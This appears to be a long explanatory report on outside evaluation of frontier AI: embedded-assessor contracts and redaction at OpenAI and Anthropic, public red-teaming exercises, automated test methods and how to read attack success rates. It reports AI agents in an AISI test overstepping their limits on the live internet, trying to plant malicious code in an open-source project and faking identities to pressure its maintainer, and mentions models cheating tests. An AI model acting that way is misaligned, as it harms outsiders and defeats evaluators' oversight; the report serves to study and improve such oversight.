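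Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors on 16 November, and two of them described their terms in detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project for six people. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

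| Evaluator and developer | Duration | Scope | Redaction and delay | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Under way since October 2026 | Risk assessments, with access to internal tools and systems | Anthropic can redact but not veto | METR takes no money from developers |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Whether models try to subvert human control during training, tests and internal use | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material and for delays | OpenAI, in money or computing |
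| Goodfire at OpenAI | Continuing collaboration | Study of models' internals to monitor and debug training | Goodfire publishes findings as work proceeds, under OpenAI's general rules | OpenAI, in money or computing |
| METR at OpenAI | First phase covers one training run | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a test of its monitoring planned | OpenAI's general rules on redaction and delay | METR takes no money from developers |
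| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | As for Apollo Research, plus a ban on publishing results about internal-only models | No fee; OpenAI covers computing |
| AISI with several developers | Continuing agreements | Models before and after release | Contract terms not public | British taxpayers |
| The American centre at NIST with five developers | Continuing agreements | Models before and after release, some with safeguards removed | Contract terms not public | American taxpayers |

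METR can afford to refuse fees because donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026. OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of neural networks, looks least like a third-party evaluation. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favor, but a firm that a client has tried to buy is in an awkward position to criticize that client.

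OpenAI's rules about contact with its employees are unusually strict. Apollo Research's staff can speak freely only with people OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Von Arx told NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

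Apollo Research also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer says that the monitor was off for a week, and no log survives. Apollo Research would ask OpenAI to confirm this. If OpenAI declined, Apollo Research could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but could not publish the engineer's claim. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also means that an employee worried about a cover-up has to raise the matter through the company that might be responsible.

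Apollo Research's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, including questions it could not assess, partly makes up for this. Apollo calls such disclosure "meta-transparency". Transluce has a similar right and will report what extra access it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. These disclosures let readers tell whether an evaluator found no problems or lacked the access to check for them.

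The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to make up for. Transluce will examine at least one such model and might find that it deceives its testers. OpenAI's staff may already be using that model to write code and run experiments. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete findings, but Transluce could not publish this one. Even if the committee did nothing, the published report might be reassuring, because it would cover only released models.

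OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling its White House Accord pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks that may well be true, but that the programme falls short of Altman's own promise. Both judgements can be correct because the pledge, as Anthropic summarises it, does not specify a level of access or a right to publish, and a developer could fulfil it by hiring one firm for a week.

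Government evaluators do not automatically get more access. A founder of the US government's AI safety work at NIST wrote in Tech Policy Press that evaluation teams needed to work inside the leading developers, but that the government's team had neither the funding nor the access to do so. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, says the secrecy of the newer White House framework prevents independent scholars from checking its evaluations.

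Some access is becoming a legal requirement. From 2028, an Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries of them, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already commits its signatories to give outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Hurel and colleagues note that people disagree about what counts as sufficient, so developers and evaluators will probably keep negotiating it.

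### Reading a redacted report

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research.

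Suppose a reader initially thinks a claim in such a report is as likely to be true as false. The published evidence is twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, and the withheld evidence is five times as probable. The evaluator, who has seen both, gets odds of ten to one, or about 91%. The reader, counting only the published evidence, gets two to one, or about 67%. To accept the higher figure, the reader has to trust the evaluator's interpretation of documents that no outsider can see.

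METR's assessment depended heavily on interpretation. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it. A sceptic with the same documents might have treated the redacted evidence as neutral and stayed at 67%. Other experts could normally debate the interpretation in public, but the redactions prevent this.

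METR reduced the damage by listing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see which conclusions depend on missing material, although METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Unmarked deletions would have been much worse, because the report would still look complete. If a tester found ten flaws and the developer quietly removed the four most serious from the report, the retailer might reasonably rent the model.

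Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, because a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace of improvement would help competitors do the same. It would also help legislators decide whether to intervene, and Anthropic has an interest in that decision. A rule against deleting findings just because they are unfavorable is hard to enforce when the same sentence can be both a trade secret and a matter of public concern. The report's conclusions still became public. According to NPR, the report raised concern about how close leading companies are to using AI to build more powerful AI without human help, and people in the field called for new regulation.

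Earlier in the year, METR had used a more cautious procedure for several developers at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it first wrote each company a private report. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public version. Each company saw the criticisms of it before anyone else did, which gave it time to correct errors and prepare a reply.

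Delays cause a different problem from redactions. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to repair a flaw before an assessor publishes it. Security researchers often give software companies about 90 days for the same purpose, because publishing a working attack at once would help criminals. But a retailer that signs a contract during those 90 days won't know about the flaw. A fixed limit keeps this risk small, while an open-ended delay could last until the developer has replaced the model and the finding no longer interests anyone.

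### Five conditions and the developers' principles

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 set out five conditions for embedded evaluations. In short, they are:

1. Evaluators should be independent of the companies and keep full editorial control.
2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and have unfiltered contact with the company's board.
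4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, whether through lawsuits or by cutting off their funding.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

The letter presents AEF-1, the Forum's standard, as one way to write down such conditions. METR, SecureBio and Transluce adopted it early, and Transluce will also use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. AEF-1 is therefore useful as a common form for disclosing terms, even though Bak-Coleman has shown how much it permits. An evaluation can follow AEF-1 and still fall far short of the letter's fifth condition, as Transluce's six-week pilot does.

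Developers and evaluators agree most about the second condition. OpenAI expects several assessors to examine different parts of its work according to their expertise, and it has engaged four. The two groups disagree most about the fifth condition. Under the letter's version, the company has to justify each document it withholds. The Frontier Model Forum, writing for the developers a year before the letter, recommended giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary". Under that principle, an evaluator has to justify each document it asks for, and it can't ask for documents it doesn't know exist.

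Anthropic's arrangement with METR is much closer to the fifth condition than to the Frontier Model Forum's principle, so the developers no longer share a position. OpenAI's position is somewhere between the condition and the principle. In its September document, OpenAI said that access should let assessors "challenge our assumptions", but it offered gray-box access for testing safeguards, and its November contracts define the scope of each project in advance.

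The letter allows published findings to be redacted to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, provided that the process has a time limit. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence could probably be classed as protecting intellectual property, so the letter would permit much of what made METR's assessment hard to check. A stricter rule, however, might lead developers to show evaluators less. The letter also calls on companies to narrow their confidentiality agreements, whereas the Frontier Model Forum lists compliance with such agreements among the qualities that make an assessor fit for access. The Forum's four general principles cover rigour, expertise, access and security, but none of them protects an evaluator that reaches an unwelcome conclusion.

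Transluce's contract shows how the first condition can be weakened in practice. Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI approves each staff member Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want to know who is entering its offices, but OpenAI could also use the clause to keep out a researcher who has criticised it. Outsiders would struggle to tell which had happened unless Transluce reported every rejection. If the two sides disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee, which is independent of management but still part of the organisation being examined.

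### Why developers hold back

Trade secrets are the reason developers give most openly for limiting disclosure. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some information, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive, and some could help malicious people. Training a frontier model is expensive, and a competitor could copy a useful technique from a single paragraph. Evaluators also work for several developers at once. METR has staff inside Anthropic and a contract with OpenAI, so each company has to trust it not to pass ideas to the other, even accidentally.

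Security justifies limits on some kinds of access more than on others. Hurel and colleagues identify seven risks, including theft of the model, stolen login details and access that continues after a project ends. Evaluators are tempting targets because they are small organisations that hold several companies' secrets. In 2026 METR disclosed two incidents, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got no sensitive information. An intruder who copied unreleased weights from a small nonprofit would do far more damage than METR's findings could easily make up for.

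The tests can also go wrong. AISI deliberately gave OpenAI's models internet access during a hacking test so that they could work as a real attacker would, and this became one of the incidents that OpenAI later disclosed. A developer that gives testers a model without its safeguards may be held responsible for what happens to other people's computers.

Limits on access are easiest to defend when they protect customer data, and the Forum's letter accepts such limits. An evaluator reading a developer's logs could come across a retailer's refund records or somebody's medical questions, which the customers never agreed to show to METR or Transluce. Developers can often remove names or supply only conversations between their own staff and the model, though this makes it harder to study the problems real customers run into.

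The security argument is much weaker when evaluators work in the developer's offices on the developer's computers, where they cannot easily copy anything. It then mainly justifies keeping weights from leaving the building. It does not explain why evaluators OpenAI has already vetted cannot talk to engineers who are not on its list. OpenAI might want to keep unrelated projects secret, or it might want to control what evaluators hear.

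### Whether access produces evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that leading companies' promises to let outside evaluators see their operations do not ensure useful results. An evaluator with a company laptop and a desk may lack the skill to interpret what it sees, or may run out of time. EconoTimes reports that Hugging Face is discussing an evaluation role with Anthropic, and that its head of policy, Irene Solaiman, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

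METR's assessment partly supports the objection, since METR remained unsure what much of the evidence meant even with employee-like access and skilled staff. Repeatability is a bigger problem. If two black-box testers disagree about a released model, a third can run the same prompts, but nobody can repeat METR's reading of Anthropic's internal documents unless Anthropic gives them access. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, the computer security researcher Thorsten Holz wrote that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened when research models broke into other organisations' systems.

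Deeper access therefore improves the evaluator's evidence more than the reader's. Readers benefit when evaluators commit in advance to a claim that evidence could contradict. According to Constantin, OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, and says it should name the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. "Our monitoring flags at least 90% of attempts by agents to leave the test environment" meets that definition, while "Our monitoring is effective" is too vague. A second team with the same access could check the first team's conclusion about the 90% claim.

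Evaluators still need more access. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* argues that Apollo Research, METR and the American centre lack the time and model access they need for rigorous tests. Transluce's six weeks may be enough to judge whether a set of tests for deception is sensible, but are unlikely to be enough to design a better set, run it and investigate every surprising result.

### Researchers whom nobody invited

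These contracts cover only evaluators that a developer has chosen. University researchers, journalists and customers can also find dangerous flaws, usually through ordinary accounts. Developers' terms of service often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so these people risk losing their accounts or being sued.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues ask developers to promise two kinds of protection. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who do research in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for that research, or would restore them after an appeal. Longpre and colleagues consider programmes that grant access to selected researchers a poor substitute because the company still decides who takes part.

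A researcher testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make anthrax sends the same messages as somebody who wants to make it. If the developer waits to find out which one it is dealing with, it may act too late. It could ask researchers to register before doing the most dangerous tests, and protect other researchers after the fact. Registration gives the company back some control over who may test its system, so a neutral body such as a university or a government institute might be better placed to run it.

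Good faith is also open to dispute, as it was after Cathedral broke into Anthropic's business systems. A safe harbour would not have ended that argument, but clear rules about how much data a researcher may open would have narrowed it. Conventional security has had longer to work on this problem, and in 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, however, and tricking a chatbot into giving harmful advice may not count as security research.

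A safe harbour doesn't give researchers access to unreleased models or internal logs, so it cannot replace embedded evaluators. Its advantage is that uninvited researchers have no future access to lose and no redaction clause to obey. The retailer could offer a safe harbour too. On a public page, it could invite people to test its agent with invented orders, promise not to sue them, and ask for 30 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Someone who found that the agent reveals addresses could then report it safely.

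## How the tests are done

An outside evaluator with access to a new model may want to know how much it would help a beginner break into small online shops like the retailer's. Two government guides cover part of this job, automated evaluation, in which software gives a model a set of tasks and grades its answers. NIST published the first, a draft of NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which builds on the draft and gives third-party evaluators more specific advice.

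### One evaluation from start to finish

The evaluator first decides what to measure. "Hacking ability" is too vague, so it might choose "the ability to guide a beginner through breaking into a small company's website". The network says evaluators should write down this definition, and what it leaves out, before they run any tests. If the ability has parts, such as finding a weakness and writing a program to exploit it, they should measure each part separately. Otherwise a model that is excellent at one and hopeless at the other would look mediocre.

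The evaluator also needs a threat model, a description of who might attack, their skill and resources, and their goal. Here the attacker is a beginner with a laptop who wants to steal customers' card details. AISI suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations with people of the right skill level, because an expert's precise question can draw out an answer that a beginner would not get. AISI also found that models' scores vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about a model's ability in the others.

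The network assumes that evaluators will take their tasks from existing tests, and advises them to read some of the questions themselves. A test stops being useful for comparing models once the best ones all get nearly everything right. Suppose the evaluator finds a private set of 200 suitable questions, which are unlikely to be in the model's training data.

The evaluator then tries to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. This includes letting the model reason for longer and trying different instructions, since a model can score badly simply because the instructions suited a different model. But an evaluator who tunes the instructions on the same questions that produce the final score will overestimate the model. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends using two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80%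 of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, and not looking at the final questions in advance.

With 200 questions, that might mean sets of 5, 150 and 45. A score of 60% on 45 questions has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, compared with about 7 points on all 200. Careful elicitation therefore makes the score less precise unless the evaluator has plenty of questions. The network acknowledges that its percentages are only a rule of thumb.

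The evaluator also has to decide whether to test with the model's safeguards on or off, and to state and justify the choice.

Before the full run, the evaluator tries the test on a few questions to catch mistakes. It then asks each question several times, because a model's answers vary even on settings meant to remove randomness. It records the exact version of the model and which company hosts it, since the same model can perform worse on one company's servers than on another's. If early scores are far below the developer's, the evaluator should find out why before continuing.

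Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade. To grade longer answers, evaluators often use a second language model with a marking scheme and compare a sample of its grades with human grades. They also need a rule for combining repeated attempts. A model that solves a task in 30% of attempts scores 30% if the evaluator averages them, but 83% if the rule is at least one success in five attempts. The second rule suits security evaluations better, because a criminal can keep trying and will notice when something works.

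Evaluators debug the tests throughout by reading transcripts, especially of failures and odd results, because an average score doesn't show what went wrong. The model may have misunderstood the instructions, or given a polite refusal that the software marked as a wrong answer. It may have got a high score by cheating, for example by finding the solution in a file that the testers left behind. When there are too many transcripts to read, another model can scan them, though people should check a sample of its judgements.

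The evaluator reports the score with its margin of error, the settings and the known limitations, and keeps the full logs. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute argues for being as open as possible about aims and methods, but would withhold dangerous questions and successful attacks.

In an early account, AISI estimated that automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If the results were worrying, it would add one to two weeks of manual work and, in the most serious cases, several weeks of full expert red-teaming.

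### What the guidance leaves out

The evaluator in this example could follow every step and report that the model scored 60%, give or take 14 points, without knowing whether a model with that score is dangerous. The network's guide does not cover how to interpret results. In the long term, AISI aims to define in advance which results would cross a danger threshold, but it first has to work out how each ability could lead to real harm.

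The guide also leaves out red-teaming, tests of agents, uplift studies and the design of new tests. The retailer would miss these most, because its product is an agent and it wants to know whether someone can attack it. The network started with automated tests because new evaluators will probably run them first, and it plans to pay particular attention to agents next. For now, it refers people who test agents to several other sources, including a protocol from METR, and people who design uplift studies to RAND. The public guidance therefore relies partly on private organisations' methods.

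The draft from NIST, the American standards institute, does cover agents and how to analyse and report results, but it too deals only with automated benchmarks. In a *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University urged NIST to consider agents' reliability as well as their capabilities. An agent that usually handles refunds correctly can still be unusable if nobody can predict when it will fail. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method, proposed in August, that organisations can use to build their own evaluations, including of agents.

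### Public and private practice compared

| Method | What the tester does | Public example | Private example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tasks | Uses software to set tasks and grade the results | CAISSI's estimate of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro was behind the frontier | METR's 38 software tasks for Claude Mythos 5 |
| Simulated network | Gives an agent a hacking exercise in an artificial network | AISI's cyber ranges | Irregular's tests for developers |
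| Safeguard test | Tries to get forbidden help from a model | AISI's anthrax test | FAR.AI's estimates of what it costs to defeat four models' protections |
| Expert red-teaming | Explores a scenario or goal by hand | AISI's probing by subject experts | Haize Labs' work on GPT-4o |
| Public red-teaming | Invites many people to attack a product | Exercises in the United States and Singapore | Gray Swan's prize contests |
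| Uplift study | Compares people with and without AI help | AISI's comparisons with internet search | RAND's advice on study design |
| Penetration test | Looks for weaknesses in a whole application | Government red-teaming of OpenAI's agents, the nearest equivalent | Trail of Bits' work for companies that deploy AI |

Government bodies tend to test what models can do in areas that affect national security. AISI said it chose the risks that could do the most harm, areas where the state has special expertise, and work that others were not already doing. Firms that serve deployers look mostly for faults in one application, because those are the faults the client can fix.

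This division depends more on who needs the results than on whether the tester is public or private. Irregular is a private firm, but it tests hacking abilities because developers want to know about them. Public bodies have also moved towards testing products. CyberScoop reported that the American and British institutes had extended their work with OpenAI to red-teaming its agents. According to OpenAI, the American institute's work provided insights into two new vulnerabilities.

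NIST's programme for grading models on unpublished data will begin with models that interpret images, PYMNTS reports. In the private sector, Promptfoo offers software that red-teams an application automatically and matches the results to NIST's framework for managing AI risks, though a clean result does not mean that NIST has approved the application.

A cyber range imitates a real organisation's network, and an agent has to complete many steps in it on its own. This tests whether a model can combine skills that a question set would test separately.

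Uplift studies come closest to the harm evaluators worry about, but they are slow. The researchers have to decide how skilled the participants should be, how long they get, whether they can search the internet, and how to make sure they try hard. They also need harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous one. Suppose 20% of beginners complete a harmless laboratory exercise with a search engine and 35% do so with a model. The uplift is 15 percentage points, and the researchers can note how that model scored on an automated test. Later, a similar score from a new model would be a quick warning sign.

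Public and private evaluators share many tools. AISI's free software, Inspect, sends prompts to models, runs agents, grades results and keeps logs, and it includes many public tests. The network recommends Inspect or Moonshot, a similar package from Singapore, because custom code tends to contain more errors and is harder for others to reuse. A fault in Inspect could affect everyone who relies on it, but anyone can read the code to check for faults.

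They also run contests together. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one that the American centre held with Gray Swan and AISI.

### Red-teaming by the public

Developers' own red teams can miss problems because their members are too alike, know too much about the product, or look mainly for harms the company has already listed. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) proposes public exercises as a remedy and describes three held in late 2024. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit, helped organise all three.

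The largest evaluation was part of a pilot for NIST's programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Five organisations submitted seven AI applications, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). NIST gave the applications fixed lists of prompts, asked red-teamers to make them break their rules, and had ordinary users try realistic tasks and fill in questionnaires. Any adult living in the United States could apply to join the red team, and 457 people enrolled.

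The tasks were deliberately harmless. Some testers tried to make an application give away the plot of a television series, which stood in for secrets such as personal data. Others tried to get recipes with ingredients the user couldn't eat, or false travel directions. An application also failed if it withheld permitted information. Security testers could use this rule more widely, since without it an agent could pass a fraud test by refusing every refund, including legitimate ones.

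The pilot's results are more informative about grading than about the seven applications. Seven people annotated 508 conversations (NIST, 2025). In 741 judgements of whether an application had broken a rule, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and couldn't tell in the other 111 cases (15%). A smaller, calibrated set of 267 judgements contained 49 violations (18%). Annotators will probably find it harder to judge whether a chatbot has helped a terrorist than whether it has spoiled a television plot.

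NIST also combined the evidence into risk scores out of 10. In the three examples it published, the overall score is the worst score from the three kinds of test. One meal planner got 6.3 overall because it did badly on a fixed list of eight prompts, although it scored only 3.4 in red-teaming and 2.8 in ordinary use. Someone who saw only the overall score might wrongly assume that attackers had broken the planner.

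*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) advises against using such scores to compare models directly until the method can express uncertainty better. NIST also matched its questions to the quality it was measuring only after the testing, whereas the network wants evaluators to define that quality beforehand. In future, NIST plans to do the matching at the design stage. In September 2026 it published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations.

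Some of ARIA's highest scorers went on to a second exercise that October at CAMLIS, a machine learning and information security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Four companies had volunteered AI products for office work, including tools that generate video or answer questions about documents. The testers attacked the products and judged whether NIST's list of generative AI risks was useful for planning such attacks.

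According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways past the safeguards of four AI products in two days. The results stayed unpublished, reportedly for political reasons, so the products' customers could not learn what the testers had found. In *unofficial publication* (2025), a participant confirms that the team's report never came out, notes that the date was January 2025, when the presidency changed hands, and invites readers to draw their own conclusions. Kennedy and colleagues later described the exercise's design but did not name the government partner.

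Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran the third exercise to test for harmful stereotypes. On 5 November 2024, experts in culture, languages and AI from nine Asian countries tested four models and produced over 1,000 successful prompts in English and regional languages, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* lists the models as Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and AI Singapore's SEA-LION. More than 300 people continued the work online in December.

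Stereotypes are not a security weakness in the usual sense, but testers who work only in English could also miss security failures in other languages. The exercise also gave Singapore's government material for building new automated tests. In the next round, reported in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tested whether applications leak data, which is closer to what the retailer needs.

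The three exercises were all called "red-teaming" but had little else in common. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found no agreement on what the practice should cover, how to organise it or how to judge the results. They warn that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater".

### When a test reaches the outside world

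On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. An agent running on Claude Mythos 5 had tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project, and had created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

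AISI had been comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2, in one of its 35. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

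In Irregular's tests, a configuration error had connected models to the internet. AISI connected them on purpose, partly so that they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as evaluators commonly do. Nobody had told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. In some runs, faulty instructions implied that the task could not be solved within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

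According to Out-Law, a legal news service, some commentators wondered whether incidents like this were stunts to show off the developers' new tools. That seems unlikely here, since AISI mostly exposes its own mistakes in its account.

After the incident, AISI decided to require its testers to justify internet access each time. It began building monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and finer network controls for its ranges. It is also adding checks that each task has a legitimate solution. By the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour. AISI said it intended to have METR review the incident independently.

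After the accidental connections, Anthropic similarly wrote that it would have helped to check every route to the internet before the tests and watch the logs during them. It then searched its records, using Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. Anthropic reported that the search found the four incidents it already knew about and nothing else as serious. NIST has since published practices for preparing for incidents during training and evaluation.

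Tighter controls can make a test less realistic, so evaluators of frontier models will still sometimes have to take risks. The retailer's tester rarely has to, because it can attack a copy of the agent that isn't connected to the payment system.

### Evaluators as targets

METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents on 31 August, both of which began with ordinary mistakes. In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server, using an application that AI had largely written. A fault in the application silently switched off its login check and left it open to the internet for several days. An attacker took a key to public models and used about $600,000 worth of computing over three weeks.

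METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use a lot of computing power and produce many error messages. The developer was also providing the computing for free, so there was no bill to attract attention and no spending limit. Afterwards, METR tightened its rules on keeping its keys and data on outside machines. It also introduced a security review for applications that researchers put online and added spending alerts where possible.

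In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models began probing METR's public systems and trying to trick its staff. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to search a database of unpublished evaluation results. The database was supposed to hold nothing sensitive, but it included some output from restricted models. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. The hackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read any private data.

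METR then separated its public applications from its internal systems, hired a head of security and paid a security firm, Calif, to attack its defences. It had told the relevant developer about the March theft during its investigation, but the public learned of it only five months later. AISI published its report within a week of discovering its own incident, though it had more reason to hurry because its agents had targeted outsiders.

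## What a test result does and does not show

An attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed under stated rules. Suppose a tester makes 500 attempts to get a false refund or a stranger's address from the retailer's agent, and 10 work. The rate is 2%. A second tester could examine the same agent in the same week and honestly report 21%, by adding easier goals, or 87%, by counting the share of goals achieved within a hundred attempts.

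*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), written by a team at Microsoft, argues that people often compare attack success rates when they shouldn't. It draws a parallel with medicine, where no doctor would call a new treatment better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. Comparisons of attacks on AI often contain this kind of mistake, and a larger sample does not correct it. A comparison is fair only if the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing and each estimate is accurate.

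### Goals and graders

Suppose attackers can get the agent to write a rude message in 40% of attempts but to reveal an address in only 2%. A tester who divides the attempts equally between the two goals will report an overall success rate of 21%, while one who uses 90% of them to seek addresses will report 5.8%. The retailer should care much more about the addresses, so it needs a separate rate for each goal.

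The grader, which decides whether an attack worked, can be a person, another language model or a program that searches the answer for certain words. A crude program might count every answer without the word "sorry" as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is useless. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore distinguish between what the grader marks as a success and what a perfect judge would. Even a grader that applies a precise rule without error may not measure safety, for example if the rule counts an attack as successful whenever the answer contains the word "hibiscus".

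Small grading errors have a larger effect on the result when a tester repeats each attack. Suppose an agent resists every attack, but the grader wrongly marks 1% of its harmless answers as successful attacks. With one attempt per goal, the tester will report an attack success rate of about 1%. With 100 attempts per goal, and a rule that one success is enough, the tester will report about 63%.

### Repeated attempts

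If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That chance is 18% for ten attempts and 87% for a hundred.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the firm's safety tests, reports how often attempts to break 24 models succeeded in a contest held in November 2026. The success rate was lowest against GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3% of attempts, and highest against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4%. The table shows what these rates would mean for an attacker who keeps trying, if attempts were independent.

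| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 | In 100 | In 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 11.4% | 70% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Readers can easily misread a success rate if they don't know how many attempts it covers. Nemotron was also included in a different Gray Swan test, which used hidden instructions. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that attackers in that test succeeded 94.3% of the time with 15 attempts. If success meant that at least one of the 15 attempts worked, a success rate of about 17% per attempt would be enough to produce that figure.

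Attempts are independent if the result of one does not change the chance that the next will succeed. This often isn't true. Suppose 2% of prompts always get past a model's safeguards and the other 98% never do. The attack success rate is then 2% whether each prompt is tried once or a hundred times. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this with 100 harmful prompts while varying the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The average success rate for a single attempt barely changed except at the highest temperatures, but the chances for individual prompts became much more varied as the temperature rose, which affects how much an attacker gains by trying again. Two models with the same single-attempt rate can therefore differ greatly in how well they resist a persistent attacker.

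Attackers also learn from their failures, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed, and some attackers are much better than others. In one of Gray Swan's contests, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. If every attempt had had a 2.8% chance of success, a person who made 100 attempts would have had a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. But only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever succeeded. Some of the others probably gave up after a few messages, but differences in skill must also have mattered. The average success rate therefore probably understates what a skilled attacker could do.

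An earlier contest, which Gray Swan ran with AISI over a month in spring 2025, had a success rate of 3.4%, with 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts against 22 models (Gray Swan, 2025). The fall from 3.4% to 2.8% does not show that models became safer, because the models, goals and participants all differed.

A company can limit the number of attempts an attacker gets. If a retailer suspends a customer's account after three suspicious messages, an attack with a 2% chance of success per attempt has about a 6% chance of succeeding from that account. The limit protects the retailer much less if the attacker can open a new account in a minute.

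### When testers find nothing

If a tester makes 300 random attempts and none succeeds, the retailer can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%, because an agent with a true rate of 1% would block all 300 attempts only about 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is three divided by the number of attempts, so 3,000 failed attempts would put the rate below about 0.1%.

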